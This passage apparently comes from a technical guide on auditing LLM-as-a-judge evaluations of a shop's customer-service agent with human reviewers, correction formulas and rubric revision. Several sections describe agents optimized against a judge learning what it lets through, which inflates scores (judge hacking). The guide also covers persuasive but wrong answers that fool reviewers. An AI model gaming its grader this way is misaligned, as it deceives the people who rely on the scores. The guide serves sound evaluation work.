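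The participants were laypeople judging crimes, a task fairly different from grading chat transcripts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied a task closer to the shop's. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggested tags. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the unaided groups' tags. A score of 1 would mean it found every right tag and added no wrong ones. The same output scored 0.79 when compared with the tags of people who had seen its suggestions.

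The suggestions saved no time, but they made reviewers more confident and their choices more alike. Telling reviewers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. When GPT-4's tags were highlighted, all five reviewers chose 38 percent of them, up from 8 percent without help. A team that judges its labels by how often reviewers agree would have preferred the assisted ones. The task has no answer key, so some suggestions may have improved the tags, and experts might have resisted the suggestions better than crowdworkers did. Either way, a team can't use labels that a model helped write to measure how good that model is.

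The effect is not always this large. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) used both arrangements to check an automated scorer that looks for manipulation between AI agents. Annotators first answered questions about the transcripts without seeing the scorer's findings, and they matched the scorer on 75 percent of answers. They then saw the findings and judged whether each was correct, accepting between 76 and 89 percent, depending on the type of finding. The two sets of questions differed, so anchoring may account for little of the gap.

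### How anchored corrections spoil the judge

Many teams feed reviewers' corrections back to the judge, for example as worked examples in its prompt. Suppose the shop's judge gets 30 of 100 conversations wrong, and reviewers who can see its verdicts correct 12 of these and accept the other 18. The 12 corrections help, but the 18 wrong verdicts now look like human labels, and any that end up in the prompt will teach the judge to repeat its mistakes. Measured against these labels, the judge also appears to be 88 percent accurate, when its true accuracy is 70 percent.

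This contamination is the University of New Hampshire's main objection to correction loops. The errors that survive are also likely to be plausible ones, which an agent under optimization tends to produce. Replacing the reviewer with a second model would not remove the problem. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), earlier scores sway LLM judges too, so a model that gives a second opinion should not see those scores either.

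### What blind labels can and can't tell a team

Hiding the judge's labels from reviewers takes almost no effort, and it can reveal which way the judge leans. For *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators labeled 48 model responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous without seeing the judge's labels. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it had almost always marked a response incorrect that the annotators considered correct. Reviewers who saw the judge's labels first might have adopted its stricter reading. A team that knows the judge is too strict can fix its prompt or allow for the error.

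The same test shows how much blind reviewers differ. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.63 between annotators and 0.70 between the judge and the annotators' majority. On responses cut off at a length limit, kappa between annotators fell to 0.14. Adding more annotators would not have helped, because they couldn't have graded the missing text either.

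Teams also have to decide how many readers must object to overturn an automatic label. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) required two blind readers to agree before reversing one. This rule prevents a single careless reader from changing the results, but it also keeps the automatic label whenever the readers split. The study therefore recalculated its results with one objection being enough to reverse a label. The shop might set different rules for different errors. For example, one reader's objection could be enough to fail a reply that promised money the customer will not get.

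The University of New Hampshire agrees that blind labeling removes anchoring but objects that it gives the reviewer no support. The reviewer has to read a long answer, keep a complicated rubric in mind and reduce everything to one number. Two reviewers will interpret the rubric differently or overlook different facts, and their standards may shift as they grade. The number doesn't record any of this, so when reviewers disagree, the team can't tell whether one of them missed a sentence or cares less about tone.

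### Writing down what a good answer must contain

The alternative that Dietz proposes is to ask people what a good answer contains instead of how good an answer is. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a prototype tool for this. It is built around "nuggets", which are single pieces of information that an answer should include or avoid. Researchers who evaluate search systems have used nuggets for more than twenty years, but people used to match them to answers by hand, which was expensive. In the prototype, a language model does the matching:

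1. The expert reads answers from several systems in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights passages that matter or writes notes about them.
2. A language model rewrites each highlight or note as a standard question, which the expert can edit. The model may not propose facts of its own.
3. The expert marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
4. Before saving it, the expert sees which answers the judge would match to it, with quotations, and rewrites it if it catches too much or too little.
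5. The judge looks for every nugget in every answer and records the passage that supports each match.

In one example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes that the fruit's popularity has increased crime. The model turns this into a question about how rising demand for avocados contributed to crime. At the shop, the nuggets for a reply about a late refund might be that it must state how long the bank takes, should mention the reference number and must not promise a date. An employee who knows the policy could write these three nuggets in a few minutes, and the judge could check them in thousands of conversations. If someone disputes a score, the team can look up the nugget and the passage behind it.

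The design makes sense, but Dietz reports no test of whether evaluations improve. An expert who starts from existing answers may overlook something that all of them left out. A language model still judges the matches, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' training experiments, judges often gave credit for facts that an answer only implied, so a person should check a blind sample of matches. In the last step of the workflow, the tool shows the expert the resulting ranking of systems and lets them adjust the category weights if the ranking doesn't match their own impression. An expert with a favorite system could keep adjusting the weights until it wins, even without meaning to. Setting the weights on one group of questions and ranking the systems on another would reduce this risk.

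Researchers also disagree about who should supply the criteria. Dietz bars the model from suggesting any, because suggestions would bring back the circularity the method is meant to avoid. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining criteria from experts, lay users and models in stages, to balance quality against cost. A model can produce a longer list, but an agent that runs on a similar model will probably guess many of the criteria on it.

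### Reading transcripts and comparing answers

A list of facts won't help if the test itself is broken, and a reviewer who only applies the rubric may not notice. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent at first. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance and had results that couldn't be reproduced exactly. The model scored 95 percent after the team fixed these faults and gave it a less restrictive software setup. In another test, the same model failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and a reviewer checking the verdict against the rubric would have confirmed the failure.

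Reading whole transcripts without a rubric is the best way to find such cases, because the reader isn't limited to questions written in advance. But it is slow, and two readers will notice different things. Anthropic suggests reading a sample every week and saving structured studies with trained raters for calibrating judges and for subjective tasks. Reading transcripts helps the team discover what kinds of fault exist, but they need a random sample and a fixed question to learn how common a fault is.

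Comparing two answers side by side is easier than scoring either one alone, and it reveals small differences. Goel and colleagues used this method to show that experts preferred the trained model's research plans. But the shop can't learn from a comparison whether the winning reply was good enough to send, and the reasons people give for their choices are unreliable.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. One participant had preferred an account of how the planet Venus became associated with the devil. The next page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

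This experiment shows that a fluent reason is poor evidence of a careful reading. It doesn't show that the choices were careless, because the swaps came after them. If the shop uses reviewers' reasons to decide how to change its agent, it should ask them, while both answers are still on the screen, to quote the sentence that decided their choice.

### A review protocol at Meta

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a protocol that combines several of these methods. Meta's agents answer customers on behalf of businesses, using each business's own catalogue, price list and procedures. A judge and a human reviewer independently label every sampled conversation, and the human can't see the judge's output. If they agree, their label is final. If they disagree, the conversation goes to a second reviewer, who sees both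 labels and the judge's reasoning. Meta chooses this reviewer based on measured quality. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

The response to a disagreement between a reviewer and the judge depends on its cause. A reviewer's mistake leads to retraining for the reviewer, a judge's mistake to a change in the judge, and an unclear rule to a new guideline. Reviewers also receive unannounced test conversations with known answers in their normal queue. Tests every two weeks led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments.

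Luo and Gao compared the judge alone, people alone and the combined process on whether the agent had completed the customer's task:

| | Judge alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent A: completed tasks recognized | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Agent B: accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Agent B: completed tasks recognized | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |

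The combined process did best on both agents. The human reviewers recognized more of Agent A's completed tasks than the judge did, but the judge recognized more of Agent B's, so neither could have replaced the other.

The accuracy figures warrant some caution. Together with Luo and Gao's precision figures, they imply that Agent A completed only about a third of its tasks, so someone who marked every conversation as incomplete without reading it would have been about 67 percent accurate, nearly as accurate as the human reviewers. Luo and Gao also report no confidence intervals. The figures for Agent A match 59 correct labels out of 78 for the judge, 53 for the human reviewers and 64 for the combined process. If 78 was the sample size, the combined process labeled only five more conversations correctly than the judge did.

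The comparison also gives the combined process an advantage, because it had a second, stronger reviewer for every dispute. Human labels alone might also have improved if two people had labeled each conversation and a third had settled their disagreements. Luo and Gao call the evidence observational and don't claim that the combination is better in general.

The protocol has two weak points. The first is that nobody rechecks a label when the judge and the reviewers of Agent A agree. If they made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about 8 percent of the time, and with only two possible labels, they would agree on the wrong one. The share is higher if a certain kind of reply fools both of them.

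*Beyond Belief* (2026) used a simple remedy when checking how models respond to misinformation. A third annotator graded 20 replies without being told which ones had been disputed. The first annotator had disagreed with an automated grader on ten of them, and two human annotators had already agreed on the other ten. The shop could likewise mix a random tenth of the undisputed conversations in with the disputed ones.

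The other weak point is that the second reviewer sees the judge's reasoning, which did harm in Agudo and colleagues' experiments. It may matter less here, because the reviewer also sees a conflicting human label and knows that either the judge or the first human reviewer must be wrong. Still, asking the second reviewer for a label before revealing the other two would add only a few seconds of software time.

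In Meta's record, auditors found that both the judge and the human reviewers improved over the first four and a half months, then leveled off for about ten weeks. After that, the human labels matched the auditors' labels on every question the audit covered. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' quality from then on as unmeasurable and say that nobody should report a figure for it, even though a dashboard would have shown perfect reviewers.

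It is unclear why the disagreements stopped. The auditors may have begun to confirm whatever label they saw, or the reviewers' labels may have become the reference. Whatever the cause, a review that never finds an error is probably no longer independent. The shop could test for this by adding a few conversations with known faults to those the auditors check.

### When people are the weaker judge

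Human labels are often bad for ordinary reasons, such as fatigue, haste or poor instructions. On Agent B, Meta's reviewers missed nearly half of the completed tasks. On another measure, one product's reviewers found only 24 percent of the cases in which a business had failed to supply needed information. They found 81 percent after an investigation, which was possible only because someone was measuring their performance.

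People are also unreliable at catching the errors that matter most. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants supervised an algorithm's estimates of how well other people had performed. They changed 64 percent of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those with the largest errors. When they did change an estimate, they made smaller adjustments to the ones with the largest errors than to the others.

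Wrong answers can also persuade reviewers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found over three rounds of evaluation that people treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Some evaluators gave the same score for different reasons, so even unanimous scores could hide a disagreement. An agent that learns to add references would score well with such reviewers and with many LLM judges, so a human audit would fail to expose it. Asking reviewers to open two of the references and say whether they support the claim would be a better test than asking for an overall score.

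Careful reviewers can still disagree because their tastes differ. Customers differ on whether a joke in a refund message is charming or insulting, and training won't bring reviewers to one right answer. A majority vote hides this disagreement, so for questions of taste, the shop should record how the votes split. A reply that four people like and one finds offensive is different from a reply that all five find acceptable.

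Experts make mistakes even on questions that have a right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that a program can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of them. The organizers went back to the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

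The physicists changed their answers after seeing Astra's, which could have caused anchoring, but they were able to check the changes by redoing the calculation. Astra's answers only helped them find where to look for errors. A reviewer who changes a grade for empathy after seeing the judge's grade has no comparable check. The procedure would probably miss a problem on which the physicist and the model made the same error. Such a match is unlikely when the answers are this hard to guess, although some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

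Results like these strengthen the case for leaving people out of routine grading, at least on technical questions with checkable answers, but they don't show that models are dependable reviewers of one another. Wu also pressed fifteen LLM judges to reconsider a preference they had just expressed, and the typical model reversed it 91 percent of the time.

### Where to use reviewers and how to help them

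Human review is most useful when the right verdict depends on something outside the text, such as what the shop's policy was meant to achieve or how a customer would take a remark, and least useful when code can check the result. Tasks that consist mainly of searching through documents fall in between. At Meta's last reported audit, the judge had a higher net detection rate than the human comparison group for missing business information, perhaps because people's attention lapses when they have to compare every customer question with the whole catalogue. The human group was still slightly better at detecting failures of the agent itself.

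For long technical work, a person shouldn't have to grade everything from scratch. Chandra and colleagues' procedure suggests a better division of labor, in which a program compares answers and an expert redoes the work where they differ and in a few cases where they agree.

Software can make this easier without revealing the verdict. It should show the order record and the relevant policy next to the conversation, let the reviewer answer "can't tell", and hide the version number so that developers can't favor their own changes. Models can help after the reviewer has recorded a first label. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers in several languages and saw the model's output only after making their own initial judgments. An expert who later reviewed the disagreements found that the model had caught clues that people had missed, such as an Italian diner's complaint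 that a dish did not look vegetarian.

If a reviewer must see the AI's answer first, a warning that the AI can be wrong may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a message made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias, though the participants were laypeople doing a simulated medical task. A warning protects less than hiding the answer does, but it only requires adding one sentence to the screen.

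A small team can fit most of this into ten hours a week. At five minutes per conversation, two hours are enough to read 24 conversations with no rubric. Two reviewers can spend three hours each labeling the same 36 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. That leaves two hours for a third person to review the disagreements, mixed with a few cases on which everyone agreed.

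## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting its scores

Once people have labeled a random sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, a team can count how often the judge passes bad replies and how often it fails good ones. The team can then use these two error rates and the judge's pass rate to estimate the share of replies that are good. The error rates apply only to that judge and that version of the agent, so they go out of date when an optimizer changes the agent.

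### From a pass rate to an estimate of quality

Suppose the online shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations, and careful reviewers would call 600 of them good. The judge's verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

| | Good according to people | Bad according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Judge fails | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 540 of the 600 good conversations and 120 of the 400 bad ones, so its true-positive rate (TPR) is 0.90, its false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.30 and its net detection rate is 0.60. The dashboard shows a pass rate of 66 percent, although the agent's true pass rate is 60 percent.

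The judge's passes consist of good conversations that it recognizes and bad ones that it lets through. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate and $q$ the observed one, then

$$q=\text{TPR}\,\theta+\text{FPR}\,(1-\theta)=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\theta$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction formula:

$$\theta=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the shop, the formula gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.60, which is the true pass rate. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, with the same two error rates as an example. A judge with these error rates scores an agent too high if its true pass rate is below 75 percent and too low if it is above, because a very good agent has few bad replies for the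 judge to pass by mistake and many good ones for it to fail.

The judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the agent improved from 60 to 90 percent, its score would rise only from 66 to 84. As long as the error rates stay the same, the change in score equals the real change multiplied by the net detection rate.

### Why agreement is a poor guide

Teams often report the judge's rate of agreement with people, which here is 82 percent (820 of 1,000 conversations). That rate depends heavily on the share of conversations the agent handled properly. If that share were 95 percent, a judge that passed every conversation would agree with people 95 percent of the time but have a net detection rate of zero.

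*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from Meta in which the worse of two judges agreed more often with the correct labels. The judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. The first judge found 63 of them and the second found 47, but the first also raised more false alarms. The second therefore agreed with the correct labels 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the first, and had a higher F1 score, another common measure. But its net detection rate was only 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the first, so any real difference between two models would have looked smaller in its scores.

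In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, picking the one with the highest balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for plain accuracy and 62 percent for F1. Balanced accuracy is the net detection rate (NDR) rescaled as (NDR + 1)/2. The simulation drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 1, so many judges were worse than guessing. The advantage may differ among judges that a team would seriously consider.

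Agreement among reviewers can mislead in the same way. According to Luo and Gao, agreement can fall while the labels get better. Reviewers who mark nearly every conversation as a failure will agree almost perfectly, but they start to disagree when some of them learn to recognize the successes. Measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, still depend on the mix of good and bad cases.

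The net detection rate treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The shop may mind the judge passing a false promise of a refund much more than failing a good reply, so it should also report the two rates separately.

### Old error rates and a new agent

The shop now optimizes its agent against the judge, and the pass rate rises from 66 to 74 percent. The team corrects the new rate using the error rates from its first audit and gets (0.74 − 0.30)/0.60, or 73 percent, an apparent gain of 13 points over the earlier corrected rate of 60 percent.

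A fresh audit then finds that the judge still passes 90 percent of good conversations but now passes 50 percent of bad ones, because the agent has learned what the judge lets through. With the new rates, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.50)/0.40, or 60 percent, so the agent has not improved.

The outdated correction was worse than no correction, since the raw score had suggested a gain of only 8 points. Li (2026) shows why in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. Bad conversations make up 40 percent of the total, and the judge now passes an extra 20 percent of them, which adds 8 points to the raw score. The formula then divides those 8 points by the old net detection rate of 0.60, which turns them into 13. The team would not have noticed the problem from a margin of error either. If the first audit had covered 800 conversations, the 95 percent interval around the wrong figure would have run from about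 69 to 77 percent.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with small models trained on school mathematics with LLM judges. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) breaks down a judge's pass rate in the same way and notes that the judge can overstate quality by at most the share of wrong answers, which is 40 points for the shop's agent.

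Li's own data show that a judge's error rates can change even when nobody trains against it. Li had three LLM judges decide whether code from 35 public versions of one coding agent, mostly running on different models, had fixed 250 software problems, and compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. One judge passed 2 percent of the failed fixes from one version and 69 percent of those from another. On the same tasks, the judges passed failed fixes from the stronger half of the versions 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half, apparently because better agents make more convincing mistakes.

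Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The judges' raw scores misstated the difference between the two versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the scores with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. Some of this increase was ordinary noise, which the formula magnifies when the net detection rate is low. Here the rate was typically between 0.19 and 0.38. But in simulations where the judge treated all versions alike, the correction multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had a much smaller error after correction, 5.2 points, on the part of the data it graded.

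Using the same judge error rates to correct the scores of two different models is just as risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two judges' raw scores put Gemma about 12 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind under one judge and 22 under the other. The intervals around these figures were far from Gemma's true 4.8-point lead. One judge had a net detection rate of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which Fiedler treats as a reason to distrust any estimate based on it.

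Many teams have the judge regrade a fixed set of labeled outputs from time to time. This can reveal that a provider has changed the model behind the judge, but not the kind of judge drift in the shop's example, where the judge and the fixed set both stay the same. Detecting that drift requires labels on the new agent's outputs.

The shop therefore has to measure the error rates again after every round of optimization. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 25 configurations of customer-service agents. The judge ranked the full set well, but when two agents' true success rates were within 10 points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time. Recalibrating its scores on some of the data did not help on the rest. The paper recommends a new audit whenever the configuration changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. The team can't audit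 each of the dozens of small edits an optimizer may make in a run, but it can audit the finished version before releasing it.

### How many labels an audit needs

People have to label enough bad conversations to pin down the false-positive rate. For a rate near 0.30, a 95 percent margin of 5 points requires

$$\frac{1.96^2\times0.30\times0.70}{0.05^2}\approx 320$$

bad conversations. Nobody knows which ones are bad before people have read them. Since 40 percent of the shop's conversations are bad, it needs about 800 random labels to find 320. At five minutes each, that is 67 hours of reading. The same sample contains about 480 good conversations, which is enough to measure the true-positive rate within 3 points.

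As the agent improves, bad conversations become rarer and the audit needs more labels. If only 5 percent of conversations were bad, the team would need to label 6,400 randomly chosen conversations to find 320 bad ones. It could label a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious, but it would then have to weight the results to correct for the oversampling, or the error rates would be wrong.

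A smaller audit can still catch a large change. About 40 of 100 random conversations are bad, so the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08. An audit of this size would usually detect a jump from 0.30 to 0.50 and takes about eight hours of reading.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the corrected score. Apart from small adjustments that make it more reliable in small samples, the standard error is

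$$\frac{1}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the audit. The first term under the root almost disappears when the judge has graded many thousands of conversations. With 800 labels, the shop's first corrected score is 60 percent, give or take 4.3 points. For the optimized agent, the margin is 6.8 points, mainly because the formula now divides by 0.40.

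Yet the share of good conversations among those same 800 labels, calculated without the judge, has a margin of only 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than this simpler estimate. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs and half of the outputs are good, it has to be right at least 85 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. On an easier benchmark, even the inexpensive GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

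Lee and colleagues still prefer the formula because a team can measure the error rates once and reuse them, even if the share of good outputs changes. But this works only while the error rates stay fixed, and optimizing an agent against a judge tends to change them. A team that has to collect new labels anyway can use them more efficiently than the formula does.

### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

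Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average gap between human and judge on the audited ones:

$$\hat\theta=\text{judge's pass rate on all outputs}+\text{average of (human label}-\text{judge's label)}$$

Suppose the shop audits 400 of the optimized agent's conversations. People pass 244 of them, or 61 percent, and the judge passes 300, or 75 percent, so the gap is −14 points. Adding that gap to the judge's 74 percent pass rate over all conversations gives an estimate of 60 percent. Human labels alone would have given 61 percent. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the whole, which suggests that the sample was a little easier than average, and the method adjusts for that difference.

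How much the judge adds depends on how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For 400 audited conversations and a very large number of judge verdicts, their formulas give these standard errors for the shop:

| Method | Original judge rates | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
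| Human labels alone | 2.45 points | 2.45 points |
| Correction formula with fresh error rates | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple | 2.1 | 2.45 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.9 | 2.2 |

After optimization, the simple method is no better than ignoring the judge. The tuned method fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels less well. Here the best weight falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Before optimization, the judge's verdicts are worth about 250 human labels on top of the 400, and afterward about 100. The corrected score is now right, but the drift has removed most of what the judge added to the team's measurements.

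Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the correction formula is always less precise than even the simple method unless the judge is perfect. In their test on votes from Chatbot Arena, with between 40 and 50 human labels for each pair of models, the formula's 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of much use. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should.

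These guarantees require the audit sample to be drawn at random from the outputs the team wants to measure. The gap also goes out of date, just as error rates do. Applying the first round's gap of −6 points to the new score of 74 would give 68 percent, which is still 8 points too high. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results did not influence which outputs people labeled, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A reviewer who starts with the judge's most surprising verdicts and stops when the estimate looks right breaks that assumption.

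A judge saves even less work in testing whether a new version beats the old one. Li simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, with labels for both versions on every task. Labels alone gave an interval 14.9 points wide. The tuned method narrowed it to 14.2, but the simple method widened it to 19.8. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on a few tasks, and the judges were not good at telling which version had solved those. Trusting the judges alone would have been worse, because in eight of the 60 comparisons their scores showed a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm.

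On a small team, two reviewers who both label the same 36 conversations a week will have 144 after a month. That is enough to estimate quality within about 7 points, if the agent does not change during that month. The reviewers could detect a serious decline, but they could not confirm a 3-point gain shown on the dashboard.

### What the human labels measure

All of these methods pull the score toward the human labels, so they help only if the labels measure the right thing. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate how satisfied a customer would be with each of 150 conversations. In 57.5 percent of the conversations they rated as satisfying, the customer did not get what they wanted, almost the same share as in the whole sample. A judge corrected toward those ratings would estimate satisfaction accurately but would not measure whether customers got what they wanted.

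It can also be unclear whether the judge or the reference is wrong. In one of Li's tests, two customer-service agents worked for a simulated retailer. A database check put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge GPT-6 Sol put it almost 18 points ahead. The retailer's policy barred agents from using a tool and answering the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge often gave that as its reason for failing them. The database check didn't cover the rule. If the retailer cares about the rule, the judge's score reflects a real fault that the database check missed, and correcting the score would hide it.

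### Meta's audits

Luo and Gao report the longest series of such measurements. Meta's judges look for two kinds of failure in conversations between customers and business agents. In the first, the agent could have handled the request but did not. In the second, the business had never supplied the information that the agent needed. A "positive" here is a failure, so the true-positive rate is the share of failures that the judges catch. Auditors labeled live conversations independently, and the net detection rates were as follows:

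| Audit | Failures of the agent | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human-led review, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The panel of judges was in production for more than a year before its first audit. Reviewers found it useful as an assistant, but it did no better than guessing on the agent's failures. The measurements for individual judges had looked acceptable, and the people who worked with the judges had been making up for their errors.

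The way the system combines its verdicts may be part of the explanation. It reports that the agent failed if any one of several judges finds a fault. If eight judges each independently raise a false alarm in 5 percent of clean conversations, together they wrongly flag about a third of those conversations, even though each judge looks accurate on its own. A team should therefore audit the figure it uses for decisions as well as its components.

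When the net detection rate is near zero, the reported failure rate hardly depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent had cut its failures by 10 points, the score would not have shown it, and the correction formula would have been useless because it divides by the net detection rate. At 0.55, the same improvement changes the score by 5.5 points. The rise from 0.22 to 0.55 also reduces the number of labels needed, because the variance of a corrected score scales with the inverse square of the net detection rate. Other things being equal, a team would need about six times as many labels at 0.22 as at 0.55 to get the same precision.

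The last audit does not show that people are better at one task and judges at the other. It reports no confidence intervals, and the difference of 0.06 on agent failures could easily be chance. The gap of 0.13 on missing information is larger, but in a separate series of audits on a single agent, human reviewers scored higher than the judge on the same question throughout.

It is also impossible to tell which of Meta's changes produced the improvement, because the company revised its guidelines, released new judges and retrained reviewers over the same period. In the single-agent series, the judge's net detection rate for missing information later fell by 0.07, about two fifths of its earlier gain. Luo and Gao say that a team must measure the rate again after any change to the product, its traffic, the labeling guidelines, the way people produce reference labels, or the judge's prompt or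 underlying model.

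## Revising the rubric without following the agent

An audit may show that the online shop's judge applied a faulty rubric correctly. For example, the judge might fail every reply without an apology, while reviewers pass such replies when the customer only asked about opening hours. The team then has to revise the rubric, but after weeks of reading the agent's replies, their idea of a good reply may have moved toward what the agent writes. In that case, the revised rubric would raise the agent's score even if the agent had not changed.

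### Why a rubric can't stay frozen

People don't know all their criteria in advance, so they need to revise the rubric, even though freezing it would prevent this. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen in which a language model suggests criteria and writes several automatic checks for each. The user edits the criteria and marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed their criteria as they graded. Even people who had graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades.

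Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them beforehand. The study had only nine people working on one task, so it can't show how much criteria usually change, but later tools are based on the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents one that helps users work out scoring rules from the outputs.

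In a closed loop, the outputs that reviewers read when they revise the rubric come from the agent under test. Suppose a shop's agent promises a refund within 24 hours, which no bank can guarantee, and a reviewer adds a criterion against promising a refund date. That reply prompted the criterion, but the criterion is right for any agent. A month later, the reviewers notice that the agent opens long replies with a short summary, and they like this enough to add a criterion for it. The score rises at once because the agent already writes summaries, while a different agent that solved the problem in two sentences would lose marks. Customers may like summaries too, but the only evidence so far is that the reviewers got used to them.

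The first edit lowers the current agent's score and the second raises it. A team should ask for better evidence before accepting an edit that raises the score, since an edit that follows the agent would also raise it. But the team can't refuse all such edits, because a rubric can be too strict. The CORE-Bench grader, for example, rejected a correct number for having too few decimal places.

### Aging judges and drifting raters

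The people and models that apply the rubric also change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard mathematics problems, using answers from older, weaker models. All nine did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead improved all nine judges on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so part of the loss came from outdated training. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

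The judges trained on newer answers were between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better on the old answers, so a team can usually rescore an old agent with a new judge. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training. These were small models trained specifically as judges, and the performance of a general model that reads a rubric in its prompt may change differently over time.

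A change in the judge can also shift scores suddenly. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) compared judges on nine average scores, each converted to a 100-point scale. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised eight of the nine by 2 to 7 points. Keeping the older model but telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work lowered eight of the nine, one by 23 points. A team that saw only the drop in score might have withdrawn a good agent.

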